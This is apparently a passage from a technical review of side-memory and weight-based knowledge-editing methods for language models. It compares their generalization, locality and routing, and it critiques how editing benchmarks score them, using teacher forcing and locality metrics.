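The best evidence that GRACE's problem is matching comes from changing what a codebook stores. When Fang and colleagues replaced HoReN's value vectors with low-rank adapters that took up eight times as much space, the overall scores changed by at most .01. In the ablations, changing only how HoReN matched a question to a row raised generalization from .07 to .93.

Other side memories also handle rewordings well when their matching is good. EngramEdit did so by matching exact runs of tokens, and LadderEdit did so when the test supplied the correct adapter.

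*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, 2026) presents INLAY, an editor that takes its keys from a sentence encoder, a separate network trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. INLAY gave the new answer to 87% to 89% of reworded CounterFact questions on three models. But its memory held only one edit at a time in these tests, so they never required matching a question to one of several edits.

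Storing edits separately therefore doesn't have to weaken generalization. The evidence that a remedy works in long runs is weaker, because the only long codebook runs with high generalization come from HoReN's own developers.

### From rewordings to consequences

An edit should also change the answers that follow from it. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the model should say it is in France but still give the same height.

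Wang and colleagues taught GPT-J a passage about each of 75 entities that became known after its training data ended. They then tested whether the model, given the same prompt as in the edit, assigned a high enough probability to real Wikipedia text about the entity. The unedited model passed 21% of the tests, MEMIT with batch editing 27%, GRACE 28% and WISE 37%. Because the prompt was unchanged, GRACE's codebook could easily match it, and GRACE did about as well as MEMIT, which edits the weights.

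RippleEdits tests the consequences of an edit more directly. It measures propagation (whether facts that follow from the edit also change) and preservation (whether other facts about the same subject stay correct). Singh ran 100 edits on two models, with the same subjects for every method. One method was retrieval-augmented prompting, which finds the relevant edit in an external list and inserts it into the prompt as text. Each cell gives the overall score, propagation and preservation. The overall score works out to a weighted average in which propagation counts twice as much as preservation.

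| Method | GPT-J-6B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | .07 / .03 / .17 | .15 / .04 / .37 |
| Retrieval-augmented prompting | .40 / .46 / .28 | .44 / .45 / .41 |
| WISE | .34 / .48 / .07 | .14 / .05 / .33 |
| INLAY | .23 / .31 / .05 | .29 / .35 / .17 |
| AlphaEdit | .14 / .17 / .08 | .17 / .21 / .09 |
| ROME | .13 / .17 / .06 | .15 / .16 / .11 |

WISE's scores are not directly comparable with the others, because Singh let WISE accumulate its edits in one side matrix but restored the original model after every edit for the other methods. On Qwen, WISE scored close to the unedited model, probably because its router sent most of the questions to the original weights.

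This is a single-author preprint, and some of its other results look wrong. GRACE scored zero on CounterFact with three models, even on the original wording, which a working codebook would match at distance 0. Singh attributes this to rewordings that fall outside the radius, but that can't explain the failure on the original wording. Although GRACE was not part of the RippleEdits comparison, the error is a reason to wait for a replication.

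INLAY's result shows a limit that better matching can't remove. When a row matches, INLAY makes the model output the stored answer token by token, and it intervenes only after the last layer. By then, as Singh notes, the model has no computation left to combine the new fact with anything else. INLAY therefore can't work out "France" from a stored answer of "Paris".

Questions that chain several facts are easier to repair because a program can split them into steps. Singh's first version looked for an edit at every step and stopped if it found none. It answered 5.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 22.5% for answering in one go. Most chains contained only one edited fact, so the other steps had no edit to find. When Singh used the original weights to answer those steps, accuracy rose to 47.5%.

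Retrieval-augmented prompting scored best overall on both models, and it leaves the weights frozen too. Its edits enter as text before the first layer, so the whole model can use them in reasoning. EngramEdit also adds its edits before the first layer, and it did much better on two-step questions than the methods it was compared with. So for questions about an edit's consequences, where the edit enters the model probably matters more than whether it is stored in the weights.

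## How well do side-memory editors leave other answers alone?

When a side-memory editor's router sends a question to the original weights, the design guarantees exactly the same answer as before editing. But only experiments can show whether the router sends every unrelated question there.

Locality therefore depends on two rates:

$$\text{Loc.} = 1 - f\,c$$

Here *f* is the share of unrelated questions that the router wrongly sends to the edit store, and *c* is the share of those whose answers then change. If the router misdirects 20% of unrelated questions and half of them get a new answer, locality is .90. For an editor like INLAY, which outputs the stored answer word for word, *c* is close to 1. It can be lower for WISE, whose side matrix starts as a copy of the original. Singh adds that a misrouted question gets the stored answer with full confidence, and the user gets no warning.

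### WISE without its margin loss

WISE's margin loss keeps Δ, the gap between the two matrices' outputs, small for unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues tested WISE with and without this loss on up to 1,000 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality.

| Edits | With the margin loss | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .98 / .92 / 1.00 | 1.00 / .96 / .93 |
| 10 | .94 / .88 / 1.00 | .93 / .90 / .88 |
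| 100 | .90 / .81 / 1.00 | .92 / .85 / .81 |
| 1,000 | .77 / .72 / 1.00 | .84 / .79 / .72 |

Without the loss, locality gets worse as edits accumulate, which may be due to the router's formula. Each edit changes the side matrix further, which tends to raise Δ for unrelated questions. The threshold is the smallest Δ of any edit so far, so it can only stay the same or fall.

In the Space Needle example, suppose an unrelated subject has the key (1, 0, 0.5). After the Space Needle edit, its Δ is 2.12, below the threshold of 2.83, so the router sends it to the original weights. The Pike Place Market edit raises its Δ to 3.81 and leaves the threshold at 2.83, so the router now sends it to the side matrix, although neither edit was about that subject.

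At 1,000 edits, the margin loss lowers reliability by 7 points and raises locality by 28. If a changed unrelated answer is as bad as a failed edit, the margin loss does more good than harm unless more than 80% of users' questions are about edited facts, a share that few deployed models would reach.

### How close the unrelated questions are

WISE's perfect locality in that table comes from an easy test. ZsRE's unrelated questions come from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google searches, and they don't look much like the edits. For example, *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) pairs the edit prompt "What programming language was used to write OpenCV?" with the unrelated question "nq question: who was the head of the spanish inquisition". A router could separate these by the prefix, the missing capitals and the missing question mark,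 regardless of topic.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces QAEdit, a set of 19,249 edits taken from three question-answering datasets, including Natural Questions. QAEdit reuses ZsRE's unrelated questions. The table gives WISE's locality after 1,000 sequential edits from each dataset.

| Source of the edits | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
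| ZsRE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QAEdit | .68 | .21 | .74 |
| CounterFact | .34 | .20 | .62 |

The first two rows use the same kind of unrelated questions, so the difference must come from the edits. Some QAEdit edits may resemble the unrelated questions in style, so the router could no longer use style to tell them apart. The QAEdit edits are also more varied, which may make any boundary between edits and unrelated questions harder to learn.

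WISE's locality was lowest on CounterFact, where the locality questions are about neighbouring subjects. After a single edit, it was between .83 and .85 on CounterFact and at least .99 on the other two datasets. Locality also varied with the number of edits.

GRACE's locality was at least .99 in all nine runs, but under the same scoring it retained between 1% and 42% of its edits. A router that never activated, and so applied no edits, would have perfect locality.

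### Different tests reward different boundaries

Zhang and Huang (2026) compared several routers in *When to Write and When to Suppress*. Their editor, RRDA, freezes the model and stores each edit as a line of text. If the router finds a relevant edit, RRDA inserts its text into the prompt and switches on an edit adapter, trained to make the new object more probable than the old one. For other questions, RRDA inserts nothing and switches on a locality adapter, trained to keep the original object more probable.

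They tested four routers on 1,000 edits from each dataset. The simplest looks for the edited subject's name in the question. The second also requires some words of the relation. The third is a small neural network that compares the words of the question with those of the edit. The last compares their sentence embeddings, the vectors a sentence encoder produces. The table gives the share of locality questions for which each router correctly retrieved no edit.

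| Router | CounterFact | ZsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's name | .98 | .00 |
| Subject's name and relation words | not reported | .91 |
| Small neural network | .99 | not reported |
| Sentence embeddings | .49 | .90 |

The results differ because the questions used to test locality differ. CounterFact's locality questions ask about the same relation for other subjects, so matching on the subject's name separates them from the edits almost perfectly, while sentence embeddings treat them as similar to the edits. Zhang and Huang replaced ZsRE's usual unrelated questions with ones that mostly keep the subject and change the relation. The subject's name then triggers an edit every time.

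A third dataset, MQuAKE-CF, contains questions that chain several facts, so they often use different words from the edits they depend on. Decisions based on sentence embeddings were right for all of these questions, and the small network's decisions were right for 78%.

Zhang and Huang conclude that no single rule for relevance is best everywhere. A router's score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it would do in use, where both kinds of near miss occur. They also built a harder version of CounterFact with misleading words, questions about the same subject but a different relation, and prompts that mention several subjects. The subject-name router was right 79% of the time and the small network 99%. The network had trained on similar hard negatives, which probably helped.

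The locality adapter improves the scores but gives up the guarantee that other answers will stay the same. On ZsRE, the unedited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred the protected answer on 82% of locality questions. Inserting the retrieved text without any adapter lowered this to 76%, and the full editor raised it to 88%. Since the full editor scored higher than the unedited model, the adapter must have changed some answers. Wang and colleagues count every such change as a loss of locality, even if the new answer is better.

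### What a perfect router would gain

INLAY, which Singh introduced in August 2026, recites a stored answer only if its router, or gate, finds that three conditions hold:

- The best match must be similar enough to the question.
- It must be clearly more similar than the second-best match.
- The question must concern the same relation as the edit, not just the same subject.

INLAY recites the answer by raising the score of each stored token in turn. Writing an edit takes 5 to 15 milliseconds and needs no training, and deleting the edit's row removes it completely.

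Singh used INLAY to measure how much a better router could improve results. The test had 1,689 queries from CounterFact, MQuAKE-CF and WikiUpdate. Singh supplied the edits as clean statements, as ordinary prose, and as facts extracted from the prose. For every query, Singh tried each possible action: reciting the stored answer, letting the model reason over the retrieved text, or ignoring the store and answering from the original weights.

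This makes it possible to score an ideal router that picks an action that works whenever one exists. The router answered 78.7% of the queries correctly, as did a fixed rule that recites the answer when it can and otherwise reasons over the text. The two also tied in each of the nine combinations of dataset and form. Ignoring the store worked on 19 queries, but another action also worked on each of them.

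Singh then removed the relevant edit from the store for half the queries, so that the router should ignore the remaining edits for those queries. The ideal router now beat the fixed rule by 4.2 percentage points overall. The gap was 7.9 points for the queries whose edit was missing and 0.3 points for the others. Even then, there were just 52 queries, about 3% of the total, for which ignoring the store was the only action that worked.

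Singh concludes that current benchmarks cannot measure the routing decision at all. This is too broad, because every query in the main test asked for an edited answer, so ignoring the store was almost bound to fail. CounterFact's neighbouring-subject questions, which were not among the queries, require the opposite. Singh's other results on locality show that routing does affect such scores:

- With one edit in memory, INLAY preserved 82% to 83% of answers about neighbouring subjects in CounterFact, compared with 100% of answers to ZsRE's unrelated questions.
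- With 400 edits in GPT-2 XL, raising the required lead over the second-best match from 0 to 0.15 increased locality from .57 to 1.00.

The narrower claim is sound. A score that counts only successful edits cannot reward a router for rejecting a question.

Questions about the same subject but a different relation remain INLAY's main weakness. In one test, the relation check reduced INLAY's false-firing rate from 97% to 67%. Singh found that a bug had left the check switched off in the published RippleEdits runs, but fixing it raised the overall score on GPT-J only from .225 to .228.

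The paper is an unreviewed preprint by one author. It deletes an edit from the store to create a question that no edit covers, and real questions of this kind might be much easier or harder to reject.

### Teacher forcing

Many editing scores rely on teacher forcing, in which the evaluator gives the model the question and the correct tokens so far, then checks whether it predicts the next one. Suppose the requested answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each word is one token. A model that predicts "Marie" first gets the first token wrong. The evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm" anyway, and the model may well predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen", because those words usually follow. It would then score two out of three, even though it would not have given that answer on its own.

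In ordinary use, called free generation or autoregressive decoding, each token the model outputs becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake affects everything after it. Teacher forcing also fixes the length of the answer, so it hides anything the model would have gone on to say.

Yang and colleagues separated these effects by making single edits to Llama-3-8B and scoring 3,000 QAEdit questions in different ways. Each row of the table differs from the row above in one way. The ROME column uses the repaired version, r-ROME.

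| Scoring method | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing, share of tokens that match | .985 | .965 | .998 | .908 |
| Free generation, cut to the target's length | .967 | .929 | .996 | .765 |
| A language model judges the answer | .954 | .886 | .992 | .700 |
| The model decides when to stop | .478 | .461 | .301 | .046 |
| A short instruction precedes the question | .556 | .529 | .000 | .108 |

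Scores dropped most when the model decided when to stop generating. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something false. The judge's instructions count a repeated answer as wrong, so part of the drop comes from models failing to stop, not from failing to learn the edit.

GRACE's zero in the last row probably has a different cause. The instruction changes the prompt's last token, so the question no longer matches GRACE's stored key. The model then answers from its original weights, and QAEdit keeps only questions the unedited model answered incorrectly.

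Both side-memory and weight editors did worse when edits were made sequentially. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, reliability on free generation with an instruction was at most .02 for GRACE, between .06 and .20 for WISE depending on the model, and .002 or less for ROME and MEMIT.

Jung and colleagues also ran AlphaEdit, a stronger in-weight editor, over a long sequence of MQuAKE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its reliability fell from .91 under teacher forcing to .60 under free generation, while WISE's fell from .48 to .19 and GRACE's from .31 to .04.

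Singh's test of 147 CounterFact edits to GPT-J had similar results. An edit counted as successful if the requested answer appeared in the generated text.

| Method | Successful edits |
|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 89.1% |
| ROME | 83.7% |
| MEMIT | 83.7% |
| WISE | 66.7% |
| GRACE | 0% |

The software's metric counted 141 of the 147 WISE edits as successful, but only 98 appeared in the generated text. Singh attributes the gap to the router, which gives WISE an extra way to fail during generation. The paper's AlphaEdit results are harder to reconcile. In a run of 2,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, each made separately and scored by the software's metric, AlphaEdit's reliability was only 47%. Free generation is the stricter test, so it can't explain why AlphaEdit did much better on the 147 edits.

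Yang and colleagues, Jung and colleagues, and Singh all ran GRACE through EasyEdit, an open-source toolkit for model editing, so a shared setting or fault could have lowered its scores in all three studies. Even with teacher forcing, GRACE kept only 26% to 35% of 1,000 ZsRE edits in Yang and colleagues' test, compared with 93% in Wang and colleagues' test.

### Does the locality score measure locality?

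The way researchers score locality has its own problems. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, criticize scores that compare the edited model's answers with a dataset's answers instead of the unedited model's. They took 2,000 of ZsRE's unrelated questions and asked another language model whether the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct had answered them as the dataset does. They found three faults:

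1. The model's answer agreed with the dataset's on only 33% of the questions, so on the rest there was no right answer for an edit to preserve.
2. Even when the two agreed, the wording matched exactly only 0.5% of the time. A model that says "MIT" fails if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".
3. Under teacher forcing, the model predicted 40.6% of the answer tokens when it agreed with the dataset and 37.6% when it didn't. The score mostly measured how predictable the words were.

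Their alternative compares the edited model with the unedited one. It takes each model's *k* most probable next tokens at the end of each question and measures the share that appear in both lists. If four of the top five tokens are the same, the score is 80%.

To test the scores, Liu, Xu and colleagues made 2,000 ZsRE edits in one batch with MEMIT and varied the weight its objective gives to protecting old associations. A smaller weight should damage unrelated answers more.

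| Weight on old associations | Exact match (%) | Tokens right, teacher forcing (%) | Same top token (%) | Overlap of top 10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 0.2 | 38.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.6 | 39.4 | 82.6 | 91.8 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 5.2 | 43.4 | 43.6 | 70.3 |
| 150 | 4.8 | 42.9 | 29.4 | 59.7 |

The usual scores rate every edited model above the unedited one, which makes no sense for a measure of damage. The overlap scores fall steadily as the protection weakens. On CounterFact, the share of questions whose top token did not change fell from 95.4% to 74.1%. Over the same range of weights, the standard score, which checks whether the model still prefers the old object, fell only from 89.7% to 87.1%.

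The overlap is measured only at the first token after the question, so it misses changes later in the answer. The test also assumes that MEMIT's penalty on changing old associations is a good guide to real damage, which the researchers acknowledge is only roughly true. Wang and colleagues' definition of locality already compares the edited model with the unedited one, so it avoids the mismatch with the dataset.

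The overlap score suits side memories especially well because it is exactly 100% whenever the router leaves a question to the original weights. Any lower score means the router sent some questions to the side memory. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, WISE's top token was the same as before editing on 97.7% of locality questions, compared with 76.8% for MEMIT and 71.2% for AlphaEdit. But WISE had installed few of the edits. Its reliability was 18.0%, compared with 7.6% for the unedited model.

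On ZsRE, WISE changed the top token on 47% of the unrelated questions, so its router must have fired on at least that many. These changes did not show up in the teacher-forced score, which was 39.3% for WISE and 38.6% for the unedited model. WISE's reliability in this run was barely above the unedited model's, so the settings may have been at fault.

Jung and colleagues found a similar gap after 743 ZsRE edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored locality against the dataset's answers, so the target is the unedited model's score.

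| Method | Locality, teacher forcing | Locality, free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | .388 | not reported |
| GRACE | .388 | .203 |
| WISE | .322 | .012 |
| AlphaEdit | .384 | .187 |

GRACE matches the unedited model under teacher forcing, so its free-generation score is probably close to the unedited model's too. With GRACE's score as the baseline, WISE lost nearly all of its correct answers to unrelated questions in free generation. AlphaEdit lost few, even though it has no router to protect the original weights.

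Tests of general ability after the MQuAKE edits show where WISE's trouble lies. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Unedited model | GRACE | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (Winogrande) | .748 | .748 | .738 | .716 |
| School science (ARC) | .802 | .802 | .778 | .772 |
| Mathematics (MathQA) | .390 | .390 | .394 | .404 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2) | .503 | .503 | .129 | .654 |
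| Following instructions (IFEval) | .532 | .532 | .209 | .481 |

GRACE's scores are identical to the unedited model's, which is consistent with its codebook never matching anything in these tests. WISE's scores stayed close to the unedited model's on the first three tests, where the model chooses among given options, but collapsed on the two that require it to write an answer. The prompts in those two tests are also longer and less like the short questions in ZsRE, so WISE's router may have fired on them more often. Jung and colleagues didn't report how often it fired, so their results don't show whether the drop came from routing failures or from errors that build up as the model writes.
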